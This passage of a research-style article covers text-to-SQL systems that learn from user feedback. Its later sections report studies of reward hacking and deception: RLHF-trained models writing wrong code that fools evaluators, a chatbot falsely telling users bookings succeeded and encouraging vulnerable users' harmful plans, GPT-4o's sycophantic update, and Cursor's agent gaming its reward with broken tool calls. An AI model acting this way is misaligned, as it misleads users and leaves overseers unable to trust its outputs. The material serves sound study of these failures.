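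*Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances* (Kikot, Shulgin and Xu, 2026) takes its rows from the real database instead of inventing them. This avoids a problem Zhong and colleagues had, where a generated table paired ages with birthdays that didn't match. It also preserves details such as spelling. In one example, the candidates differ only in whether they search for "East Bohemia" or "east Bohemia", and a real row shows which is right. The method outperformed the other methods when there were only two or three candidates and no reliable count of how often the parser had produced each one. Its bottleneck was the model's own errors. On one small example about credit cards and loans, the model answered wrongly in 23% or 35% of attempts, depending on the format of the tables.

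A language model can check whether a query fits the wording of a question, but it can only guess whether this user wants both of the youngest students or just one, so researchers have also continued to build systems that ask people. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes one for Python code. It shows programmers a test, such as whether a function should accept the string "aa_bb_cc", and prefers tests that split the candidate programs in half. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) had introduced the approach with simulated users. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), 15 professional developers in a trial judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with the tests as without them.

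Better models may reduce the benefit of choosing tests carefully. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, found that tests with high information gain led to more accurate code than tests the model wrote unaided, but the advantage shrank with more capable models. Their simulated users never made mistakes. In a separate guessing game, treating all candidates as equally likely worked better than using the model's probabilities. APEL may have a similar problem, because its starting weights favor popular queries even when they are wrong.

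Users can also find a question about a rule easier to answer than one about an example. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a program's behaviour in words and offers a few alternatives, such as returning one row per user or one per original record. Eighteen computer science students answered 88.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to give the output for a specific input. On tables the gap was smaller, 93.8% against 86.7%. The comparison doesn't show how well the students would have done with APEL's multiple-choice format, because picking an output from a list is easier than supplying one.

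For SQL, *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses information gain to decide which ambiguity to ask about, such as whether "after 2020" includes 2020. *ARCS* (2026) presents all the ambiguities at once, as multiple-choice questions and sliders for values, and lets users dismiss any that don't apply. In the youngest-student example, a system could ask in words whether to list everyone who shares the lowest age. The user could answer without studying a table, and the answer would hold for any data. But the system would first have to detect that ties matter, and a user who misread the question would have no example to help them notice the mistake.

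## Accept buttons on database assistants built on language models

Zhong and colleagues collected labels but did not train a parser on them. Operators can now skip that training, because a large language model can learn from examples in its prompt, the text it reads before it writes a query. In the database assistants that researchers described in 2025 and 2026, users' feedback mostly goes into a store of examples and hints, and the model's weights don't change. When a user asks a new question, software searches the store and adds the relevant entries to the prompt.

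If a user accepts the query for "papers at ACL 2016", the system saves the question with its query. When somebody later asks for "papers at ICRA 2015", the system retrieves the saved pair and adds it to the prompt, so the model can copy the query's structure. The feedback takes effect on the next question, even if the operator rents the model from another company and cannot retrain it. This is still bandit-to-supervised conversion, because the accepted query becomes a labeled example, but the example goes into a prompt instead of a training set.

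### How often the models are right without feedback

The usual test is BIRD, a benchmark of 12,751 questions with gold queries on 95 databases. In August 2026, Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* reported a top score of 82% on the BIRD leaderboard. The same post reports scores in the mid-80s for the strongest general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5, but at a cost too high for heavy use. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96%, according to BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. Model scores are rising quickly. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reported that Google's system was in first place in June with 80.04%, while GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8%.

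All these scores are approximate, because many of BIRD's gold queries are wrong. Thinking Machines reports that 52.1% of about 2,500 audited training questions had an incorrect gold query. In an audit of a smaller BIRD evaluation set, 52.8% of the questions had errors.

BIRD is also easier than real use in that many of its questions come with a hint, such as that "sodium-free" means `sodium = 0`. In a company, such knowledge is often not written down. GPT-4o, an older model, answered only about a third of BIRD's questions correctly when Cook, Patel and colleagues (2025) withheld the hints in *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL*. The new feedback systems try to collect such hints from users.

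### Four ways to turn a conversation into a lesson

Urban, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Utilizing Past User Feedback for More Accurate Text-to-SQL*, a study done largely at Amazon Web Services, consider conversations in which a user asks a question and the parser responds with a query. If the user is satisfied, they click an accept button. Otherwise, they explain what is wrong and the parser tries again, until the user either accepts a query or gives up.

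In their example, the user asks for the average number of items that each customer buys per order. The parser averages a column called `o_number`, which is only the order's identifier. The user points this out and asks the parser to group by `o_number` and count the items. Once the query is right, the user also asks for the customer's address, then accepts. Urban and colleagues compare four ways of storing what the parser could learn from this:

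| Method | What goes into the store | Entry from the example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw messages | The user's corrections, unchanged | Group by `o_number` and count the items |
| Contextualised messages | The corrections, with a condition that a language model adds | To count the items per order, group by `o_number` |
| Summaries | A language model's notes on the tables, the columns and the user | `o_number` identifies an order |
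| Question-query pairs | The first question and the accepted query | The question about average items, with its final query |

A raw message can mislead the parser on a later question that needs no grouping, so the second method adds a condition. Unlike the raw and contextualised messages, the summary records the underlying fact that `o_number` is an identifier.

The store can grow very large, so Urban and colleagues search it in two steps. The system first converts the new question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the past questions closest to it. A language model then picks the relevant entries from everything the system extracted from the conversations containing those questions. Because the search compares questions, the system retrieves a lesson about `o_number` only for questions similar to the one it came from.

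### What the stored lessons added

Urban and colleagues tested the methods on BIRD's 11 development databases and on two harder sets. Fiben has questions about a financial database with 152 tables. Fleet-Sweep is an internal Amazon set about the use of its Redshift data warehouse, with 150 tables. For each set, 70% of the questions supplied the past conversations and 30% served as the test. The parser was either Claude 3 Sonnet or the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. The table shows execution accuracy without feedback and the gain, in percentage points, from the stored lessons:

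| Dataset and model | Without feedback | Pairs | Pairs and contextualised messages | Pairs and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, Sonnet | 44.0% | +4.5 | +4.7 | +6.2 |
| BIRD, Haiku | 38.6% | +7.4 | +7.2 | +7.6 |
| Fiben, Sonnet | 34.2% | +5.5 | +5.5 | +6.8 |
| Fiben, Haiku | 23.3% | +15.0 | +20.5 | +12.3 |
| Fleet-Sweep, Sonnet | 12.8% | +9.2 | +10.3 | +14.9 |
| Fleet-Sweep, Haiku | 14.1% | +9.6 | +11.9 | +5.7 |

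Most of the gain came from the question-query pairs. Urban and colleagues explain that the final query already contains the result of every correction. Written summaries of the lessons were unreliable without the pairs, and on Fiben they cut Haiku's accuracy from 23.3% to 13.7%. The pairs also worked better than putting up to 100,000 tokens of whole past conversations into the prompt.

The largest gain, 14.9 points, was Sonnet's on Fleet-Sweep. The Fleet-Sweep accuracies that Urban and colleagues report are all consistent with a test of 156 questions, so Sonnet went from about 20 right answers to about 43 and still got nearly three quarters of the questions wrong. Their two results tables give different figures for Sonnet's gain from pairs alone on Fleet-Sweep, 7.1 points in one and 9.2 in the other. The Fiben figures are consistent with a test of only 73 questions, on which Sonnet's gain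 of 5.5 points amounts to four questions, too few to rule out chance.

Cook and colleagues at JPMorganChase found a similar pattern with GPT-4o on BIRD. They split the questions for each database in half, let the parser learn from conversations about one half, and tested it on both halves. One version of the parser read up to three similar pairs and then wrote the query in a single step. The other worked step by step and chose what to look up. Its memory could also hold written lessons, fragments of queries for common subtasks, and facts about the database.

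| Parser and memory | New questions, before | New questions, after | Questions from the conversations, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, pairs | 34.1% | 47.0% | 77.4% |
| Single step, pairs and written lessons | 34.1% | 43.7% | 64.5% |
| Step by step, pairs | 32.4% | 49.4% | 76.9% |
| Step by step, all four kinds of memory | 32.4% | 51.3% | 81.7% |

Pairs again account for most of the gain, and written lessons again made results worse in the simpler setting. The last column is lower than one might expect. With feedback, the single-step parser had reached and saved the right query for 92% of those questions, but when asked them again, it got only 77.4% right. A model does not always find or follow the right query even when the store contains it, and presumably it does not always follow a wrong one either.

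Chen, Song and Li (2026), however, found that pairs did not help in *TAHOE*, a ByteDance system. They gave GPT-5.5 the three most similar pairs from a store of 113. On 434 new questions from a difficult set for the Snowflake platform, 55.30% of its queries were right, compared with 56.16% without any examples. They suggest that loosely related examples distract the model. Their store was small and overlapped little with the test, whereas Urban and colleagues drew the past conversations and the test questions from the same databases. Cook and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be higher when more of the test questions needed knowledge that closely matched something in memory. A store of accepted queries is therefore most useful where people keep asking similar questions.

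### Users who had read the gold query

Language models played the user in all of these conversations. Urban and colleagues first used the same model that wrote the queries and gave it the same information, but its feedback did not help. They therefore switched to Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different family, and also gave it the gold query and the gold result so that it could compare the generated query with the gold one and describe the difference. Cook and colleagues did much the same with GPT-4o, which also received BIRD's hints.

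A non-expert user cannot write feedback such as "`o_number` is only an identifier", because that requires reading the query, finding the wrong column and knowing what the column holds. Even the software engineers whom Eyal and colleagues tested accepted half of the wrong SQL queries. The gains in both tables therefore show what a parser can learn from an expert who knows the answer, and Urban and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback may be worse.

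The simulated user clicked accept when a query returned the same result as the gold query, so spurious queries could also enter the store. This may not be rare, since when Thinking Machines trained a model with the same kind of check, 32.8% of the queries that passed in a pilot run were not fully equivalent to the gold query.

Urban and colleagues did run one test with careless users. In this version, the user gave feedback once and then accepted the next query, whether or not it was right. They report these gains on BIRD, in percentage points over no feedback:

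| Model and stored lessons | User accepts only matching queries | User accepts blindly after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, pairs | +4.5 | +1.4 |
| Sonnet, pairs and summaries | +6.2 | +3.3 |
| Haiku, pairs | +7.4 | +7.0 |
| Haiku, pairs and contextualised messages | +7.2 | +7.5 |

The stronger model lost about two thirds of its gain from pairs, while the weaker one lost almost nothing. Urban and colleagues suggest that a partly wrong query can still help the parser avoid common mistakes, but this doesn't explain the difference between the models. Another of their results may explain it. Five fixed examples, picked at random from the gold queries, raised Haiku's accuracy by 4.5 points and lowered Sonnet's by 0.2. Haiku apparently benefits from almost any example of the task, whereas Sonnet needs relevant examples, which help less if they are wrong. If that is right, wrong entries could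 matter more as models improve, though two models on one dataset are weak evidence.

The blind user in this test had just given a correction written with the gold query in view, whereas a real user who accepts blindly would probably not have corrected anything. Urban and colleagues also do not report how many of the blindly accepted queries were wrong, so the result does not show what rate of false acceptance a store can tolerate.

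### Turning accepted queries into rules and new examples

The systems so far store roughly what the user accepted. TAHOE goes further and has a language model write general rules, which it keeps in a Hint Bank. Syntax hints cover the demands of one SQL dialect, such as putting every table name in quotation marks. Semantic hints cover meaning, and each consists of three parts:

- **A trigger** is a phrase that describes when the hint applies, such as "log10 transformation of counts".
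- **A scope** limits the hint to one database or one user, or leaves it general.
- **Strategies** are the different ways to handle the trigger, each with a right and a wrong example.

The strategies let the system keep two conflicting interpretations. If one department wants every product that ties for first place and another wants a single name, the system can store both rules under the same trigger.

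Chen and colleagues built their Hint Bank from 113 questions with gold queries. On those questions, the share of correct queries from GPT-5.5 rose from 61.95% to 79.42%, but on 434 new questions it rose only from 56.16% to 58.06%. The syntax hints carried over well to the new questions, where the share of queries that ran rose from 90.21% to 99.14%, but the semantic hints mostly did not. The compiler supplies the feedback on syntax, so that part of the system needs no feedback from users.

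Once deployed, TAHOE would show users several candidate queries for each question, and they would accept those that give a correct result and reject the others. The system would treat an accepted query as gold. A rejected query would count as a mistake only if its result differed from that of an accepted one. If users rejected every candidate, a human reviewer would check the question. Chen and colleagues did not test this, because public benchmarks have no users.

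A wrong acceptance could do more harm here than in a store of question-query pairs. Suppose the candidates for "papers at ACL 2016" are the right query and one that omits the year, and the user accepts only the second because its longer list of results looks more complete. TAHOE would record the right query as the mistake and ask a language model to write a hint that explains the difference. The hint might be to ignore the year in questions about conferences, and its trigger could match hundreds of later questions.

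TAHOE can demote bad hints. A language model periodically compares the parser's queries with the gold queries and records how often each strategy helped and how often it misled the parser. The parser sees these rates and can ignore a strategy with a poor record. With the same hints, adding the rates raised the share of correct queries from 69.03% to 79.42%, although Chen and colleagues measured this on the questions that had produced the hints and the rates. The comparison also needs gold queries, but a deployed system would have only the queries that users accepted, so a wrongly accepted query could help confirm the rule it had produced.

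*FD-NL2SQL* (Chowdhury, Anvekar and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for doctors who search a database of cancer trials. It shows the query and its results, and the doctor can accept, modify or reject the query. Accepted and corrected queries join a bank of examples that began with 500 questions from an oncology scientist at the Mayo Clinic. The assistant splits a new question into its separate conditions, such as cancer type or trial phase, and retrieves similar examples for each. It can therefore retrieve a wrong entry for any question that shares even one condition with that entry.

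The software also makes new examples from each approved query. It changes one element, such as an operator, a column or a year, and keeps the new query if it runs and returns at least one row. A language model then writes a matching question, and no person checks the result.

How far an error spreads this way depends on its kind. If the approved query left out a condition, the language model may leave it out of the new question too, because it works mainly from the query. The new question and query would then match, and the pair would do no harm. If the query uses the wrong column, the error can survive. The database has one column for trials that required a positive test for the protein PD-L1 and another for trials that used any other biomarker. Suppose a doctor asks about PD-L1 and approves a query on the second column. The language model also receives the doctor's original question, so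 it could describe each variant as a question about PD-L1. One wrong click would then produce several examples with the same mistake.

Chowdhury and colleagues count only expert-approved queries as safe to add, but their users are experts in medicine, and they note that clinicians are rarely trained to query databases. They have not studied how clinicians use the system, so nobody knows how often a doctor would approve a query that uses the wrong column. Their published results also do not isolate the effect of feedback. With GPT-5 mini, the assistant returned exactly the right result for 39.20% of the test questions, compared with 38.33% for the same model with no examples. With the smaller GPT-5 nano, accuracy rose from 11.60% to 32.53%. Each new test question differed by one edit from a question in the starting bank, which makes retrieval look better than it would with doctors' own questions.

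### Who may give feedback on a shipped product

Oracle sells a similar mechanism as part of its database. *Feedback*, a page in the manual for Oracle's Select AI feature, describes two kinds of feedback. With positive feedback, a person confirms a query and the system stores it. With negative feedback, the person explains what is wrong with the query or what it should have done, and a language model rewrites it and the system stores the new version. For later questions, the system retrieves the most similar stored entries and adds them to the prompt as hints.

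Only the owner of the AI profile, the settings that connect a database to a language model, can give feedback. Oracle tells owners to confirm that a corrected query suits everyone who uses the profile before they submit it. It also warns against using the feature in applications where many people share the database account that owns the profile, since any of them could then change the answers that the others get. The feedback is therefore closer to a curated list of approved queries than to the flags that Iyer and colleagues collected.

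A search for 2026 systems that train a model's weights on end users' flags for database queries found none, though a company could do this without publishing it. The closest case was Snowflake's SQL autocomplete for developers. Snowflake reports that a new, smaller model raised the share of suggestions that users accept from 17.80% to 26.35%. But Snowflake used acceptance to measure success, and the training reward it describes came from another language model. Thinking Machines trained a model's weights for text-to-SQL using questions and queries that experts had checked and corrected. The model answered 91.37% of a corrected set of BIRD questions correctly with one attempt per question.

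### After a wrong query enters the store

If users accept 30% of wrong queries and reject 6.1% of correct ones, about 7% of accepted queries would be wrong with a parser that is 82% accurate, the top score on BIRD's leaderboard. With a parser that is 12.8% accurate, as Sonnet was on Fleet-Sweep without feedback, more than two thirds would be wrong.

Each wrong entry can affect many later questions. Suppose every new question retrieves three of the $n$ entries in the store and then adds one of its own, and that all entries are equally likely to come up. If a wrong entry joins when the store holds 50 entries, the expected number of prompts that include it by the time the store holds 5,000 is

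$$\sum_{n=50}^{4999} \frac{3}{n} \approx 3 \ln \frac{5000}{50} \approx 14$$

An entry added when the store already holds 2,500 would appear in only about two prompts over the same period. Early mistakes therefore appear in the most prompts, and they happen when the parser has the fewest good examples. Users also ask some kinds of questions more than others. If half of them ask about papers at a conference in some year, a wrong entry for that kind of question will appear far more often than the average entry.

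The error can also spread to later queries. When the stored query for "papers at ACL 2016" lacks the year, the model may leave the year out for "papers at ICRA 2015". If that user also accepts the query without noticing, the store gains a second faulty example, and the next question about a conference may retrieve both. The model may still get the year right, since the question mentions it. Chowdhury and colleagues reduce the risk by telling the model to give the user's question priority over the retrieved examples.

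A store is easier to correct than trained weights, because an operator can delete an entry and the next prompt will not contain it. Deleting the entry may not be enough, since it may already have led users to accept other faulty queries, and a system like TAHOE may have merged its lesson into a general hint. To undo these effects, the operator needs a record of which entries were in the prompt for each query and which conversation produced each hint. TAHOE can withdraw a recent change while it is still working on the same question, but Chen and colleagues leave the removal of outdated hints to future work, as Cook and colleagues do with memory management in general. Entries that were correct also need removing when someone renames a column or changes what it means.

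Finding the faulty entry is harder than deleting it, because the user who accepted it saw nothing wrong. An expert could catch the most influential mistakes first by reviewing the entries that the system retrieves most often. An operator could also check queries before storing them. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to do this without a gold query. One translates the query back into English and compares it with the question, so the query without the year would come back as a request for all ACL papers. The other runs the query on small invented inputs, as Zhong and colleagues did, but without involving a person. Together they flagged 64% of a strong parser's errors.

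At the rates above, users of the parser that is right 82% of the time would accept 54 wrong queries per 1,000 questions. If the check caught 64% of those, about 19 would reach the store. The real number could well be higher, because the mistakes that users overlook may be the ones that software finds hardest to detect. The check would also reject some right queries, but that does little harm, since the parser already answered those questions correctly.

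## When a parser learns to be approved instead of to be right

A parser trained on approval is rewarded when a user says yes, and users sometimes say yes to wrong answers. The parser could therefore learn to produce queries whose faults nobody notices. This is a harder problem than a wrong query in a store or a training set, which an operator can delete once somebody finds it. The harm depends on how often users are mistaken, and even more on whether their mistakes favour particular outputs.

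### Mistakes that only slow the parser down

Suppose first that appearance plays no part. Users approve every wrong output with the same probability $f$ and reject every right one with the same probability $m$. If the parser is right on a share $a$ of the questions, its expected reward is the share of its outputs that users approve:

$$V = a(1-m) + (1-a)f = f + a\,(1-m-f)$$

Each extra point of accuracy raises approval by $1-m-f$ points. As long as $m+f$ is below 1, this slope is positive, and a parser that is always right earns the highest expected reward. With the rates from the academic search trial, 6.1% and 6.3%, the slope is about 0.88, so the reward still strongly favors accuracy.

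Mistakes of this kind increase the number of judgements needed to tell right queries from wrong ones. The software engineers who judged queries in Query Plan Language approved 79% of the right ones and 47% of the wrong ones. At those rates, the gap between the approval rates of a right query and a wrong one reaches twice its standard error after about 16 judgements of each. If users approved 55% of the right queries and 45% of the wrong ones, it would take about 200 judgements of each.

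When $m+f$ equals 1, approval is unrelated to correctness, and when it exceeds 1, users approve wrong parses at a higher rate than correct ones. The same engineers' verdicts on SQL queries were above 1, with a slope of −0.25, so a parser trained on them would get the most reward by always being wrong.

### A wrong answer that looks better

Real users react to the results they see on the screen. Suppose someone asks for "papers by Ana Ruiz at ACL 2016", and Ruiz, an invented author, published nothing there that year. The correct query returns an empty table. A query that leaves out the year returns a list of her papers from other ACL meetings. Suppose 60% of users approve the empty table, while the rest think it is a malfunction, and 80% approve the list.

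If the parser shows the right query with probability $p$ and the query without the year otherwise, its expected reward is

$$0.6\,p + 0.8\,(1-p) = 0.8 - 0.2\,p$$

This is highest at $p=0$. A parser that always gets the question wrong earns 0.8, and one that always gets it right earns 0.6.

More data makes the learner more likely to favor the wrong query, because users really do approve it more often. With ten judgements of each query, the right one still gets more approvals by luck about one time in ten, but with 100 judgements of each, that happens less than one time in a thousand.

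Average error rates can hide the problem. Suppose the parser could also answer with a list of authors or a list of conferences, and users approve each of those only 5% of the time. The average rate of false acceptance over the three wrong queries is 30%. Together with the 40% of users who reject the right query, that gives $m+f=0.7$, which looks safe. But training on rewards does not choose an average wrong query. It moves towards the output with the highest approval, so the condition for going wrong compares the right query $z^*$ with the most convincing wrong one:

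$$q(x, z^*) < \max_{z\ \text{wrong}} q(x, z)$$

where $q(x,z)$ is the probability that users approve query $z$ for question $x$. An operator who knows only $f$ and $m$ cannot check this condition. The questions most at risk are those whose right answer is surprising, such as a count of zero or a list with one entry where the user expected ten.

### What four training rules do with the same approvals

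How far a parser drifts towards the query without the year depends on how the operator uses the flags. Suppose it picks its queries at random and currently shows the right one 90% of the time on questions like the one about Ruiz. Suppose also that each new parser reproduces the mix of queries in its latest training data. The table shows the share of wrong queries under four rules:

| Training rule | After one round | After ten rounds |
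|---|---|---|
| Keep the approved pairs | 13% | 66% |
| Keep them, and have an expert correct the rejected ones | 8% | 1% |
| Maximise the reward estimated from the log, with known propensities | 100% | 100% |
| Store accepted queries as examples for the prompt | 13% of new entries | Depends on how closely the model copies its examples |

Keeping approved pairs multiplies the odds of a wrong query by $0.8/0.6$ in each round. The increase is slow at first, so an operator who trains only once would hardly notice it.

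Expert corrections make the share of wrong queries shrink instead of grow. Users send 20% of the wrong queries to the expert by rejecting them, and the expert replaces these and restores the right queries that users rejected. Each round therefore leaves 80% of the previous wrong share. Corrections gradually remove a wrong query as long as users sometimes reject it. The programmer in the academic search trial therefore helped reduce the share of wrong queries as well as supplying hard examples.

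Reward maximisation is the most vulnerable of the four methods because it is the best at maximising approval. Inverse propensity scoring correctly estimates the two approval rates from a log that contains mostly the right query, so the parser with the highest estimated reward is one that always leaves out the year. Limits on how far a new system may depart from the old one, like those Amazon put on its skill routing, would slow the shift toward that parser but not change its direction.

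Stored examples go through the same selection as approved pairs, though the model may ignore some of the wrong ones.

A parser that always shows its best guess behaves differently, because the log then holds only one query per question. If that query is right, training on approved pairs preserves it. If it omits the year, 80 of 100 users approve it anyway, and an expert adds only 20 corrections. The parser then trains on four wrong pairs for each right one and will probably keep making the mistake. The correction rule loses its advantage here unless the operator gives corrections extra weight.

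The self-normalised ratio lowers the probability of outputs with below-average rewards, so it can harm the parser even when the log contains only the right query for a question. If users approve 85% of answers overall but only 60% of correct empty tables, training makes the right query less likely when its result is empty.

### Programs that pass the tests people think of

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training finds such outputs. It used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for training chatbots on people's judgements. In RLHF, a program that imitates human judgements scores each output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

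In one task, Wen and colleagues trained a model to write Python programs for difficult problems from the APPS benchmark. Each problem comes with about 34 tests, and a program counts as correct only if it passes them all. Human evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. This reward predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than true correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared to 0.49.

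Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, then judged programs the model wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. In a second task, the model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers. With the passage in front of them, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each choice was right. For this task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of such answers and one on the general preferences of chatbot users.

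| Task and reward | Change in approval | False acceptance, before and after | Judgements that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Passages, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false acceptance figures cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they compare mistakes on the same problems. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the programming result. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors judging the trained model's programs, though with so few people the difference is barely significant (p = 0.049).

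The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on tests instead, and the programs passed them. In one case, a program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one. The trained model also wrote less of the code that evaluators look for first, such as a list index that can run past the end. The same people evaluated both models, but the trained model's remaining errors were harder for them to see.

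Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions. With this reward, correctness rose, approval rose little or even fell, and false acceptance increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the larger increase in false acceptance.

### The dispute over the experiment

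Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reran part of the passage task. They found that the software had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to at least about 86% of the questions. The reward model was never given the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was true. Because the model usually could not find the right answer and was not rewarded for finding it, training could improve little besides its arguments.

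When Chandna and colleagues supplied the whole passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They conclude that the missing text caused all of the reward hacking, meaning a rise in reward without better performance on the task. Their control experiment does not quite support that. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. Restoring the text therefore explains the gain in accuracy, but the switch of model, or one of the smaller changes made with it, had already removed the hacking.

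They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the study with people. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since human judges often cannot read everything either. However, the paper does not mention the cuts, which readers would have wanted to know about when judging its claim about standard training.

The programming result has held up better, partly because nobody has rerun it. Chandna and colleagues found that the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards dense code. They also measured the released starting model's accuracy at 35%. If about 35% of the programs were right both before and after training, an 18.3-point rise in false acceptance among the other 65% would account for about 12 points of the 14.3-point rise in approval.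 This estimate is rough because the false acceptance figures come from a subset of the questions, but it suggests most of the extra approvals went to wrong programs.

The dispute may show that a parser most easily wins approval for wrong answers when it can't find the right one. Cutting passages short was an avoidable fault in an experiment, but a database parser that lacks a hint, such as the one about "sodium-free", may also have no reliable way to find the right query. It can still return a convincing list of foods.

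### Feedback from users who cannot see what happened

The judges in that study were paid to be accurate, whereas Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the feedback that customers give in passing. They started with Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and ran repeated rounds of conversations between it and simulated users. After each round, they trained the model on the conversations that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, using a method that needs only these ratings, not comparisons between outputs.

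In one of their four settings, a user asks a chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Simulated users tended to give poor feedback when the chatbot admitted the error, and during training it stopped doing so. Instead, it told users that the booking had gone through, tried to talk them out of the trip, or kept asking for details as if nothing had happened. A database assistant is in the same position when its query returns an error or no rows and it then replies in English.

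The experiment shows how a model trained on such reactions behaves, but not how many real customers would react this way, because the experimenters wrote the instructions that made the simulated users do so. Williams and colleagues also varied the number of users who reward bad behaviour when discussing their problems with a chatbot therapist. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from what it knew about them and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests of flattery and toxicity did not distinguish this model from the original.

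A parser could do this from the wording of a question alone, without recognising people. Suppose 2% of all questions resemble the one about Ana Ruiz, and the parser has been answering them correctly. If it learns to leave out the year on only those questions, its accuracy falls by 2 points and its approval rate rises by 0.4 points. An operator who watches only the approval rate would see a small improvement.

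Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed examples from safety training into each round, up to three quarters of the data. This had little effect on the behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which would have made the problem harder to notice. They also had a stronger model screen the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the screening model was worse at recognising.

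### Thumbs-up in products

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

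OpenAI had tested the update on a small share of its users, who liked it, and its other evaluations generally looked good. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision. The user test could not have caught the fault, because it measured much the same thing that the new reward had trained for. Amazon's test of relabelled requests had a milder version of this weakness.

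The episode is weaker evidence about thumbs-up training alone than it looks, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes. In its first post on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also says that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

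Cursor trains Composer, the AI agent in its code editor, on the agent's interactions with real users. The company reports that it at first discarded any example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made.

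The same loophole would exist if a parser's operator discarded queries that fail to run. If a yes counts as 1, a no as −1 and a discarded query as 0, then a query that crashes scores higher on average than one with an approval rate below 50%, so the parser would do best by crashing on questions too hard for it to reach that rate.

Chandna and colleagues dispute the evidence from paid evaluators but accept that optimising for users' feedback creates an incentive to mislead them. Carroll co-wrote both that critique and the study with simulated users, so the disagreement is about how strong the effect is in standard training, which relies on paid annotators.

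### What carries over to databases

Wen's models wrote programs and arguments about passages, Williams and colleagues' chatbot talked with simulated users, and Composer edits code, so none of these systems is a database parser.

A parser has less room to mislead than a chatbot. Its query can only return what the database contains, so it cannot invent a statistic, as one of Wen's models did to defend a wrong answer. But it can drop a condition, sort a list so that the expected names come first, or leave out a column that would have revealed the mistake. An assistant that also writes a summary of the result has much of a chatbot's freedom to mislead.

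The pressure to win approval has also been weaker. The database parsers that learned from people's marks trained on about a thousand marks or fewer, while Williams and colleagues used simulated conversations from 128,000 starting points. The danger grows once training has removed the obvious errors and the largest remaining gains come from answers that only look better.

The difficulty of judging does carry over. A non-expert user looking at a table has less to go on than Wen's evaluators, who could read the program and run it. Those evaluators were also paid to be accurate, yet they still approved almost half of the wrong programs after the model was trained.

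### Checks that do not depend on the user's eye

Wen's control experiment is the best evidence for checking outputs by running them. Rewarding programs for passing all the tests, instead of the two easiest, made the programs more correct and far less misleading. A comparable check for queries would run the parser's query and a gold query on several databases. The method in which non-programmers chose the right answer on small test databases does not need a gold query.

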